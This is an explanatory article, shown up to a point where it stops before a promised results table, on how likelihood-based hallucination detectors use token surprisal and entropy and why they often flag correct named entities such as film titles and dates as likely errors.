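# Named entities as a source of false uncertainty signals in language models

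## What do likelihood-based detectors measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities it computes from everything written so far. The text is usually fluent but sometimes false. Researchers call false or unsupported content in it a *hallucination*. *Likelihood-based detectors* look for hallucinations using the model's own probabilities, without consulting any outside source. They flag a word as possibly false if the model gave it a low probability.

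They have trouble with *named entities*, the people, places, organisations, works and dates that a text mentions. A name often has a low probability even when it is correct, so a detector can flag true statements, and it tends to do so in the parts of a text that carry the most information. To see why, one has to know what the detectors compute. (Some software uses similar scores to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. That is a question about authorship. The detectors discussed here look for factual errors.)

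### From probabilities to a flag

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka et al., 2025) tested several models, including Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The probabilities add up to 1 and form the *next-token distribution*. A decoding rule picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

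Detectors summarise each step with one of two numbers. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, including the user's question. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows as the probability falls. The unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural.

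*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \ln p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

It is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose a model is writing a biography of the actor Robert De Niro and has reached the words "He appeared in". Suppose also that each film title is a single token and that only five titles have any probability:

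| Next token | Probability | Surprisal if the model writes it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellas | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Casino | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Joker | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Heat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Ronin | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Surprisal ranges from 0.69 to 3.00 nats, depending on which title the model writes. Entropy is 1.24 nats in every case because, as Moslonka and colleagues note, it does not depend on the chosen token. Entropy is the average surprisal over many draws from the same distribution.

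Now let the model write *Heat* and finish the sentence: "He appeared in *Heat* with Al Pacino." The probabilities below are again assumed.

| Word or name | Token probabilities | Token surprisals | Mean | Above 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | no |
| appeared | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | no |
| in | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | no |
| Heat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | **yes** |
| with | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | no |
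| Al Pacino | 0.60, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.01 | 0.26 | no |

"Al Pacino" has two tokens, so its score is the mean of two surprisals. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) also averages token scores, although other rules exist, such as taking the largest. The detector then flags any word or name whose mean is above a *threshold*. With a threshold of 2.0 nats, it flags any single-token word with a probability below about 0.135. Here it flags only *Heat*, which is a *false alarm* because De Niro and Pacino did both star in the 1995 film.

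Changing the threshold would not fix this, because if the model had written *Serpico*, a Pacino film without De Niro, at the same probability of 0.05, the false title would also have scored 3.00. Yeh and colleagues show a similar case in real output, a biography in which a detector based on surprisal and entropy highlights the film title "A Bronx Tale" and the word "American", although both are accurate.

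In their dataset, HalluEntity, an "entity" is any meaningful piece of text, such as "strategic thinking", and even neutral words like "he" and "on" count. A clearer term is *text unit*. A *named entity* is narrower, covering only what tagging software such as spaCy recognises as a person, a place, a work, a date and so on. The sentence about *Heat* has six text units and two named entities. The difference matters when reading results because a detector can have a low rate of false alarms over all text units, most of which are ordinary words, and a much higher rate on names.

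Studies also differ in how they choose a detector's threshold. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) set theirs on separate validation data. Yeh and colleagues report the threshold that gives the best result on the same labelled data they use for evaluation. This shows the detector at its most favourable setting, but someone who deploys it on new text has no labels to tune it with.

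### Why people use them

The scores take little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. The detector needs only one generation and some arithmetic. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, rate sequence probability and token entropy as low in both computation and memory, with no need for training data. They rate semantic entropy as high in computation. In this method, the model answers the same question several times and the detector measures how far the answers differ in meaning. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* and also found that methods that need repeated answers consistently took more computation than those that reuse a single answer.

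Fadeeva and colleagues object to the obvious alternative, checking each statement against a reference work, because such sources are incomplete and take resources to store and search. Token scores are also practical because each belongs to a particular word, which software can highlight for the reader. Repeated answers are hard to use in this way, since a second biography of the same person may not contain the claim in question.

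A detector needs access to the model's probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model may reveal only the top few candidates at each step; OpenAI's limit was 20 when Moslonka and colleagues wrote. Entropy can still be estimated fairly well from so few candidates. In 180,000 tokens from the Mistral model, the candidates outside the top ten held less than one ten-thousandth of the probability in the median case. Where a company reveals no probabilities, a researcher can feed the text to a second, open model and use its probabilities instead. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tried this in *SelfCheckGPT* and found that the substitute worked noticeably worse.

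### How to tell whether a detector works

Take 100 text units, of which 15 are wrong, and a detector that flags 26 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all units that are wrong, here 15%. *Recall* is the share of wrong units that the detector flags, here 9 of 15, or 60%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct units that it flags, here 17 of 85, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged units that are wrong, here 9 of 26, or about 35%.

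This detector flags wrong units at three times the rate of correct ones, but about two in three of its flags are false alarms because most units are correct. If half of the units were wrong, precision would rise to 75% with the same recall and false-positive rate.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, *F1*, which is 0.44 here. Flagging all 100 units requires no skill, but it would give a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26. A weak detector may therefore get its best F1 at a threshold where it flags almost everything.

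Two other measures don't depend on a single threshold. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong unit scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) specify in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *AUPRC* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A detector with no skill has an AUPRC close to the share of units that are wrong, so 0.30 is no better than chance when 30% of the units are wrong, but twice the chance level when 15% are. Yeh and colleagues report AUPRC alongside AUROC because AUPRC ignores correct units that the detector doesn't flag. Many of these are prepositions and conjunctions, and leaving them unflagged takes little skill.

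### The assumption and its support

Likelihood-based detectors assume that a model's probabilities are lower or more spread out where its text is wrong. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has seen many mentions of the footballer in training should put a high probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the model has little information to use, so the distribution is flat and whichever word it generates is likely to be false.

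In a test on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, an early large language model, annotators labelled 1,908 sentences for factuality. Token probabilities identified the non-factual sentences with an AUPRC of 0.83. Chance alone would have given 0.73, because 73% of the sentences were non-factual, so the gain over chance was real but only 0.10.

More recent evidence also favours the assumption, though unevenly. Li and colleagues scored whole answers by *perplexity*, the exponential of the mean surprisal, which ranks answers in the same order as the mean surprisal itself. Four models had average AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.73 across 17 datasets. Individual results ranged from 0.51 on short programming tasks to 0.91 on TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions.

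A simple confidence score did worse in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026), with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.67 across nine pairings of model and benchmark. Both this paper and the one by Li and colleagues test Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and on TriviaQA. Their figures are close on HotpotQA, at 0.64 for Li and colleagues and 0.61 for Goldshtein and colleagues, but on TriviaQA they are 0.83 and 0.55. The papers score and label answers differently, which may account for much of the gap, but the results still vary too much for a single figure to describe how good these scores are.

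Even a detector with a good AUROC may be unable to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that answers one question correctly nine times out of ten, always with a certainty score of 1, and another correctly once in ten tries, always with a score of 0. The twenty answers together yield an AUROC of 0.9, although right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score. In their experiments with five reasoning models, certainty was likewise better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at identifying the right answers to a given question.

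The same thing can happen inside a text. If names are wrong more often than prepositions, and also less probable, a detector that gives names higher scores will have an AUROC above chance even if it cannot tell true names from false ones. Results for whole sentences and whole answers cannot show whether it can, which is what matters for named entities.

### The next word and the fact

The five films in the first table are all De Niro credits, so every continuation would have been true. The entropy was still 1.24 nats because the true alternatives shared the probability. It measured the model's uncertainty about the next word, not about whether De Niro had appeared in *Heat*.

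*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) distinguishes "uncertainty", the spread of a model's predictions, from "confidence", the model's belief that its prediction is correct. Only confidence can be checked against a right answer. The field mostly treats uncertainty as a stand-in for confidence. Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 evaluate an uncertainty score by how well it predicts correctness.

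Fadeeva and colleagues further divide the spread of probability into three kinds. Probability may be split between claims the model could make next, such as a person's year of graduation or their field of study. It may be split between wordings, such as "art" and "painting". Or it may be split between different contents for the same claim, such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture. Only the third kind gives a reason to suspect an error, but all three lower the probability of the token that appears, and surprisal doesn't distinguish between them.

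Entropy has the same limitation because its formula uses the probabilities and ignores which tokens carry them. In an example from Goldshtein and colleagues, a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" can have exactly the same distribution as one that splits it between "big" and "huge". A detector that receives only the probabilities cannot distinguish these cases. When the researchers also gave a trained detector the identities of the candidate tokens, its mean AUROC across three models and three benchmarks rose from 0.72 to 0.79.

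Likelihood-based detectors can also miss errors. When a model puts nearly all of its probability on a false token, both surprisal and entropy are close to zero. Moslonka and colleagues list these high-certainty hallucinations among the known difficulties of entropy-based methods. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag many more correct names.

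## How often do detectors flag correct names?

Testing whether a detector can tell true names from false ones requires texts with a label for every word, but most datasets label only whole answers or sentences. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study with the "A Bronx Tale" example, labels short text units in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The biographies contain 18,785 units, averaging 1.63 words each, and 15% of the units are hallucinated, or about 18 per biography.

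### From checked claims to labelled words

The labels are based on FActScore, a 2023 benchmark for long generated texts. It splits a biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks them against the person's Wikipedia page. It labels each fact "supported", "not supported" or, if it has nothing to do with the person, "irrelevant". Yeh and colleagues used the benchmark's 183 ChatGPT responses, except those in which the model had refused to answer, and counted supported facts as true and all others as false. Only 8.3% of the facts were irrelevant, and most of those were related to unsupported ones.

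These labels belong to sentences, while a token-based detector scores words. Yeh and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, each biography with its list of checked facts, and had it divide the text into units and label them. The instructions contained two worked examples. One is a biography of the American actor Doug Sheehan, whose opening sentence yields four facts:

| Checked fact | Label | Unit that receives the label |
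|---|---|---|
| He is an American | true | American |
| He is an actor | true | actor |
| He was born on April 27, 1949 | true | April 27, 1949 |
| He was born in Santa Monica, California | false | Santa Monica, California |

The two facts about his birth have the same structure, so GPT-4o labels the parts that differ, the date and the place. The shared part, "was born", counts as true, as do neutral words such as "on". If no other fact shares a false fact's structure, GPT-4o marks the most informative units in the sentence as false and the rest as true. Pronouns always count as true under the rules, because in a biography they usually refer to its subject. For example, if a biography credits an actor with someone else's film, the title is labeled false and "he" is labeled true.

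The worked example splits Sheehan's opening sentence into 12 units, including the full stop. Four take their label from a checked fact, and the other eight are labelled true by default. One unit is wrong, which is 1 in 12 overall but 1 in 4 of the checked units. The dataset's 15% base rate also depends on how many small words surround the facts. When a fact is false, the rules tend to mark names and dates as the wrong part, since these are usually the informative part of the sentence.

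### Surprisal and entropy barely beat flagging everything

Yeh and colleagues got the results below with Llama3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. Precision and recall are for the threshold with the best F1. The last column shows results for a detector that flags every unit, and the last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | Surprisal | Entropy | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
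| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate (derived) | about 60% | about 76% | 100% |

The false-positive rate follows from the precision $P$, the recall $R$ and the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi R (1 - P)}{P (1 - \pi)}$$

It is easier to see in an average biography, with 18 wrong units and 102 correct ones. Surprisal catches 74% of the wrong units, or about 13. These make up 18% of all its flags, so it must flag about 74 units altogether, and the other 61 are false alarms. That is 60% of the 102 correct units. Entropy catches two more errors, at the price of 17 more false alarms. (The calculation uses the three-decimal values that Yeh and colleagues report, a precision of 0.180 and a recall of 0.742 for surprisal, and 0.166 and 0.860 for entropy.)

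Highlighting these flags would mark more than three-fifths of the biography, and fewer than one in five highlights would fall on an actual error. With entropy, the highlights would cover more than three-quarters of the text.

A weak detector tends to get its best F1 by flagging a great deal, so a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the remaining flags would be hardly more trustworthy. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. For surprisal it is 0.168, slightly below the precision of 0.180 at the chosen threshold, so stricter thresholds can't have had a much higher precision, except perhaps over a very narrow range. The units with the highest surprisal were, on the whole, no more likely to be wrong than those with moderately high surprisal. Surprisal is high at the start of sentences, for instance, where errors are rare. Entropy gains a little from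 a stricter threshold, but its average precision is still only 0.18.

The AUROC of 0.57 is only slightly better than chance, and it may also overstate how informative the scores are about any particular name, because it was calculated on names together with prepositions and punctuation.

Detection was hardest in the most accurate texts. Yeh and colleagues divided the biographies into three groups by their share of wrong units. In the 54 biographies with less than 10% wrong units, the best F1 was only around 0.2, even for the three more elaborate scores they also tested. Flagging every unit in these texts would give an F1 of at most 0.18.

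### Larger models do no better

The scores came from 17 open models, ranging from phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, to the much larger Mixtral-8x22B. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for surprisal and from 0.54 to 0.66 for entropy, and phi-2 had the highest AUROC on both. Six model families included a smaller and a larger version, and the AUROC of surprisal differed by at most 0.007 between the two. For Llama3, it was 0.568 with 8 billion parameters and 0.574 with 70 billion.

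False-positive rates varied more. For the other models, the same formula gives rates of 53% to 76% for surprisal and 42% to 85% for entropy. Much of this spread probably comes from the threshold. When a score separates right from wrong so poorly, many thresholds have nearly the same F1, and small differences between models determine which threshold is best. With surprisal, for example, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B have almost the same F1 (0.296 and 0.294), but their recall is 0.70 and 0.86, and their derived false-positive rates are 53% and 70%. A figure such as "60% false positives" is therefore specific to one model at one setting, but neither surprisal nor entropy worked well at any setting on any of the 17 models.

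### Which words are wrong?

Yeh and colleagues used spaCy to tag each word with its part of speech and, where it belonged to a named entity, with the type of entity. They then counted how often each kind of word appeared in a hallucinated unit:

| Kind of word | Share of all words | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
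| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| All words outside named entities | 73.8% | 18.2% |
| Person names | not given | 13.4% |

The first five rows use part-of-speech tags and the last two use entity tags, so the categories overlap. The "numbers" row refers to the part of speech, which includes the digits in dates. Named entities as a group had nearly double the hallucination rate of other words, and many types had rates above 30%.

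These rates are per word, while the 15% for the whole dataset is per unit. This is why the rate for words outside named entities (18.2%) can be higher than the overall rate. A wrong date, for example, is one unit but several words. The difference between the two rates implies that wrong units are longer than correct ones on average.

Names contain more errors than the rest of the text, but common nouns have a slightly higher error rate than proper nouns, and the rate for adjectives is only a little lower. The large gap is between content words and function words, and part of it comes from the labelling rules, which count neutral words as true by default. Prepositions still reach 11.7%, presumably because some are part of longer units, like "in" in "his roles in soap operas". These figures give no evidence that a name is more likely to be wrong than a profession or an award described in ordinary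 words.

Person names are the exception among named entities, probably because, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, a request for a biography includes the subject's name and the model can copy it repeatedly. The 13.4% error rate therefore combines the subject's name, which is almost certain to be correct, with the names of spouses, colleagues and characters, which the model has to supply. The error rate for the supplied names must be higher than 13.4%, though the published figures don't separate the two groups. The low rate would not be a safe guide to texts where the model has to name people unprompted, such as a list of a director's collaborators.

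### Which correct words do detectors flag?

A higher error rate would justify more suspicion of names, but it wouldn't show that a detector can pick out the wrong ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 names are wrong and a detector flags 90 names at random. On average, it will flag 27 of the wrong names and 63 of the 70 correct ones. Its precision on names is 30%, well above the 18% that surprisal reached over whole biographies, but its flags contain no information about which names are correct. The false-positive rate is therefore more useful here, because it is calculated only from correct names.

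Yeh and colleagues plot false-positive and false-negative rates for organisations, dates, persons, works of art, places, nationalities and several other types. The bars have no printed values, and the accompanying text mostly compares one detector with another. The researchers report that, for every part of speech, surprisal has a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate than a score that weights tokens by their effect on the sentence's meaning. This means surprisal flags more tokens of each kind, whether correct or not. In the published version, they add that entropy behaves much like surprisal across parts of speech and entity types.

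Yeh and colleagues' most direct finding about names concerns Focus, a modified version of the sum of surprisal and entropy that scores only words whose tags mark them as keywords. Focus missed few wrong names but flagged many correct ones. With other words, it missed many wrong ones and flagged few correct ones. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the sum of surprisal and entropy separates true from false names poorly, and that both measures are often high on correct names.

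This is good evidence, but it is indirect evidence about plain surprisal. Focus also passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, which Yeh and colleagues think penalises some correct units. Some of its false alarms may therefore be unrelated to the names' own probabilities.

Plain surprisal also flags many correct words that are not names. Named entities account for about a quarter of the words in the biographies and probably a smaller share of the units, because names often have several words. Even if surprisal flagged every correct name, it would still have to flag about 45% of the other correct units to reach its overall false-positive rate of 60% at the threshold with the best F1.

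The evidence supports two statements with different degrees of confidence. Names are wrong more often than ordinary words, if ordinary words include the many small words that are true by default. The Focus detector also flags correct names more often than other correct words. Yeh and colleagues describe the same tendency for plain surprisal, but they give no pair of numbers to show its size.

### How reliable are the labels?

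Yeh and colleagues first checked GPT-4o's labelling by running it three times on a random subset. The division into units was fairly stable, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.81 (the number of units two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either). Where the units were the same, the true and false labels agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

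The researchers then reviewed the whole dataset independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Their final labels matched GPT-4o's with a kappa of 0.94. This suggests that the labels were transferred correctly from facts to words. It is weaker evidence that the facts were labelled correctly to begin with, since the researchers mainly checked that each unit matched FActScore's verdict, and they could see GPT-4o's answer.

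FActScore's verdicts depend on Wikipedia, which doesn't contain everything that is true of a person, so it can label a correct but obscure detail "not supported". When GPT-4o labelled a unit true although FActScore had rejected the fact, Yeh and colleagues searched Google and corrected the label if necessary. But if GPT-4o followed FActScore, there was no conflict to prompt a search, and the mistake could remain.

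Such mistakes would tend to make the detectors look more accurate than they are. Suppose a biography correctly names a small theatre that Wikipedia doesn't mention. If the name has a high surprisal, the detector flags it, and the false alarm counts as a success. The effect on the overall false-positive rate is probably small, because there are more than five correct units for every wrong one. It could be larger for obscure names alone, which matter most here.

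A more recent benchmark suggests that individual passages are difficult to label. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examined 2,524 passages that human annotators had marked as hallucinated and in which a detector based on GPT-5-mini had flagged nothing. GPT-5.4 classified the reasons and attributed 64% of these apparent misses to annotator mistakes. This is not an error rate for human labels in general, because it covers only cases where the detector and the annotators disagreed completely, and it relies on another model's judgement. Still, incorrect labels can make a detector's measured performance wrong by a wide margin. Disagreement about where an error begins and ends adds to the problem. When the detector's passages were too long, they exceeded the annotators' by 23 words on average. HalluEntity's short units leave less room for such disagreement.

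### Would other models and texts give the same result?

GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, but other models computed the scores. If Llama3-8B lacks knowledge that GPT-3.5 has, it may give a low probability to a correct name that GPT-3.5 generated with high confidence. To test the substitution, Yeh and colleagues had Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B write biographies and compared each model's scores on its own text with those of six other models. The correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for surprisal and from 0.80 to 0.98 for entropy. They conclude that one model's uncertainty is a faithful substitute for another's.

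That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A correlation over all tokens depends heavily on the many ordinary words that all models find similarly easy or hard to predict, so two models could correlate well overall but disagree on rare names. The test also leaves out GPT-3.5 itself. In these comparisons, phi-2 agreed least with the models that generated the text, yet it was the best detector of GPT-3.5's errors, so agreement with the generating model is a poor guide to how well a score detects errors.

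However, missing knowledge in the scoring model can't explain much of the failure. A model with 70 billion parameters should recognise many names that its 8-billion version doesn't, yet the two had almost the same AUROC. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment described earlier, substitute models worked noticeably worse than the original, which suggests that GPT-3.5's own probabilities might have given better results here. How much they would have helped with names is unknown.

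The dataset also covers only one genre, biography. Biographies are dense with dates, places and titles, and the user has supplied the subject's name in each one. Instructions or data analysis would have a different mix of words and might have a different rate of false alarms. GPT-3.5 is several generations old. If a newer model made errors in only 5% of its units, and surprisal kept the recall and false-positive rate it had here, precision would fall from 18% to about 6%.

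### What other studies add on entity types

Studies since 2025 have labelled errors in longer texts, in other languages and at the level of single tokens. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used spaCy to sort the entities in texts by Llama-3.1-8B and found that dates, persons and organisations were the most common types. The texts answered a broad set of questions that call for long replies, so dates and names are prominent outside biographies too. False alarms on them would affect a large part of the factual content.

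Several datasets classify errors by type. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, distinguishes wrong entities from wrong dates, numbers, locations and roles, and marks the exact characters at fault. Researchers could use it to find out which kinds of error a detector misses. Measuring false alarms by type requires the same classification for correct names and dates, which a scheme that covers only mistakes doesn't provide. Researchers can measure them with HalluEntity, because spaCy tags every word whether or not it is correct.

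*Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tests how well language models detect hallucinations. Across languages, the models found wrong entities easiest to detect, followed by wrong relations between entities, then sentences that were wrong as a whole. So a false name isn't inherently hard to recognise, at least for a capable model that is checking the text for errors. But this result has the same limitation, because accuracy on wrong entities measures how many errors a model catches, and a model that flagged every name would also score well.

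False alarms also occur in detectors that don't use token probabilities. In *COGUMELO at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025) treated hallucination detection as a tagging task similar to named-entity recognition. They trained moderately sized language models to mark passages likely to be wrong, using both correct and deliberately falsified answers. The larger models seemed to draw on background knowledge, while the smaller ones seemed to take shortcuts that led to more false positives.

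Much lower rates are possible in other subjects. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors to score every token of a mathematical solution. On solutions without errors, their 8-billion-parameter detector wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version flagged less than 11%. These rates are far below 60%, but they come from a trained detector applied to proofs and calculations, while the 60% comes from an untrained score applied to biographies. A reader can check a step in a calculation against the lines above it, but needs outside information to check whether the subject of a biography was born in Santa Monica.

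## Why can a true name have a low probability?

*A Bronx Tale* (1993), the correct film title from the earlier example, comes first in a list of three of Taral Hicks's films in a biography of the American actress and singer. The others are *Just Cause* (1995) and *Belly* (1998). Yeh and colleagues attribute the false alarm to the order of the list. After "appearing in films such as", the model could start with any of several titles and still be accurate. It divides the probability among them, so each title gets a relatively low share.

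Suppose the model would name only these three films and has no preferred order. The first title then has a probability of 1/3 and a surprisal of 1.10 nats. Two candidates remain for the second place, so that title scores 0.69, and the last scores 0. The three titles are equally true, but the first looks doubtful and the last looks certain. (In the actual biography they are in order of release. A model that tends to list films by date would give the earliest one more than a third of the probability.)

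Yeh and colleagues illustrate their explanation with this one sentence and give no probabilities for the competing titles. Experiments that vary the number of true answers provide stronger evidence, but the arithmetic already shows how large the effect could be.

### More true names, higher scores

If $k$ true names are equally likely and nothing else has any probability, each has a probability of $1/k$. The entropy is

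$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{1}{k} = \ln k$$

and the surprisal of whichever name appears is also $\ln k$. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different sources of uncertainty affect detectors, derives the same result for whole answers. Two true names give 0.69 nats, eight give 2.08 and twenty give 3.00. The threshold of 2.0 nats from the earlier example would therefore flag every title once eight films were equally likely, although the model could not make a mistake.

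Real distributions are less even, because a model usually gives an actor's famous films more probability than the others. This lowers the entropy below $\ln k$ but raises the surprisal of the less famous titles above it.

### The same distribution with a different risk

The next example compares two sentences about Robert De Niro, who was born in 1943. The probabilities are assumed, and each title or year is again a single token.

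| Probability | "He appeared in ..." | True? | "He was born in ..." | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Goodfellas | yes | 1942 | no |
| 0.30 | Casino | yes | 1943 | yes |
| 0.30 | Heat | yes | 1944 | no |
| 0.10 | another title | perhaps | another year | no |

Both distributions have an entropy of 1.31 nats, and each of the three leading options has a surprisal of 1.20 nats. Neither score can distinguish the two cases, even though when answers are sampled at random, the film is wrong at most 10% of the time and the year is wrong 70% of the time. A detector with a threshold of 1.0 nat would flag every title and every year. At least 90% of its flags on films would be false alarms, compared with 30% on years.

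Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, described the problem before the current generation of chatbots. They divided the vocabulary into suitable tokens $S$ and unsuitable tokens $U$, those that would make the text false, and split the entropy accordingly:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in S} p(v) \ln p(v) \; - \sum_{v \in U} p(v) \ln p(v)$$

If "another title" in the table is false, the suitable part for the films is 1.08 nats and the unsuitable part is 0.23. For the birth years, the suitable part is 0.36 nats and the unsuitable part is 0.95. Both totals are 1.31 nats, but only the unsuitable part is directly related to the chance of an error.

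Xiao and Wang point out that the chance of a hallucination can be near zero only if the unsuitable part is near zero, but the two don't always rise together. For example, a single false token with a probability of 0.99 adds just 0.01 nats to that part. The split also can't detect hallucinations by itself, since computing it requires knowing which tokens are false.

Total entropy was nevertheless a useful warning of errors in their experiments, which tested models that caption photographs and a model that turns tables into sentences. In one captioning model, 3% of the verbs were wrong at the lowest entropy levels and 44% at the highest. When the table model's sentences were grouped by average entropy, 99% were faithful to the table in the lowest group and 41% in the highest. A photograph or a table restricts what a true sentence can contain, which may be why entropy worked better on these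 tasks than on biographies.

One result from the tables shows uncertainty without error. Sentences with medium entropy included more of the table's facts than the human-written reference in 17% of cases, compared with 8% for low entropy and 5% for high entropy. Xiao and Wang suggest that facts that references include only sometimes have higher uncertainty than facts they almost always include. The uncertainty would then be about whether to mention a fact, even if the fact itself is clear from the table.

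They also trained several copies of each captioning model and separated the copies' average entropy from their disagreement. Disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination than average entropy did in all four models (0.27 to 0.36, against 0.13 to 0.30). This fits the film example, because copies that had all learned the same three films could each have high entropy without disagreeing.

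### Which claim, which wording, which value?

A true name also competes with words that are not rival names. The three kinds of uncertainty that Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish can all occur at a single token. Take a biography of the novelist Vladimir Nabokov, who was born in Saint Petersburg in 1899, at the point where the model has written "He was born in". The next token settles whether the sentence gives a place or a year, which place it is, and how to spell it. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, which makes the token's probability a product:

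$$p(x) = P(\text{claim type}) \times P(\text{value} \mid \text{claim type}) \times P(\text{wording} \mid \text{value})$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each choice adds its own share of surprisal. With assumed probabilities, and with the first token standing for the whole name:

| Choice | Selected | Alternative | Probability of selection | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
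| Claim | place of birth | year of birth | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Value | Saint Petersburg | Moscow | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Wording | "St." | "Saint" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All three | "St." | | 0.225 | 1.49 |

The model gives Nabokov's actual birthplace nine times the probability of the wrong city, but the correct token still has a surprisal of 1.49 nats. Only 0.11 nats of that comes from uncertainty about where he was born.

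Different types of claim also compete in real output. In a biography that Fadeeva and colleagues generated with Vicuna 13b, an open model, the candidates for one position included "Norway" and several years. The other false alarm in the Hicks biography, on "American", may have a similar cause. After "Taral Hicks is an", the model could have stated her profession instead of her nationality.

Wording matters particularly for people, because one person can be named in many ways. A text about the Beatles can refer to "Sir Paul McCartney", "Paul McCartney" or "McCartney", and each version starts with a different token. Cities, universities and organisations also have short forms, translations and abbreviations.

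Fadeeva and colleagues built a corrected score, *claim-conditioned probability*, meant to measure only the doubt about the value. It counts two alternatives as rival values only if one contradicts the other. The birth years 1943 and 1944 are rivals because De Niro can't have been born in both. He can have appeared in both *Casino* and *Heat*, so the score treats those titles as separate claims that the model could make in any order, even though the choice between them seems at first to concern the value.

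### Why prepositions score lower

Function words have far fewer plausible alternatives than names. After "He was born", English grammar and usage leave only a few likely continuations, chiefly "in", "on" and "to". English has few prepositions, and the surrounding words usually determine which one fits. By contrast, "He worked with" can precede the name of any colleague, and grammar doesn't narrow the list.

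A preposition can also carry some of the uncertainty that a name would otherwise have. A date is almost certain to follow "born on", so the choice between place and date has already affected the probability of "on". Either can follow "born in", so the choice affects the probability of the next token instead.

Nor does every name face much competition. "The capital of France is" leaves one true answer, and the subject of a biography has few rivals when the text mentions them again. Equally, many ordinary nouns and adjectives occupy open positions, such as the object of "She enjoyed". The account therefore predicts false alarms wherever many true continuations are possible. Names are prominent among these cases without being the only ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that surprisal must also flag many correct words outside names. (A name can also have a low probability because it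 is rare in the training text, which is a separate cause.)

### Do single-answer questions produce fewer false alarms?

If true alternatives cause the false alarms, detectors should work better when a question has only one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* tests this with 539 matched pairs of questions. One question in each pair has more than one right answer, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The other covers the same subject but includes a clue that leaves only one right answer. Human annotators checked every question, and the models' answers were similar in length for both versions.

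The table gives results for the summed surprisal of the whole answer:

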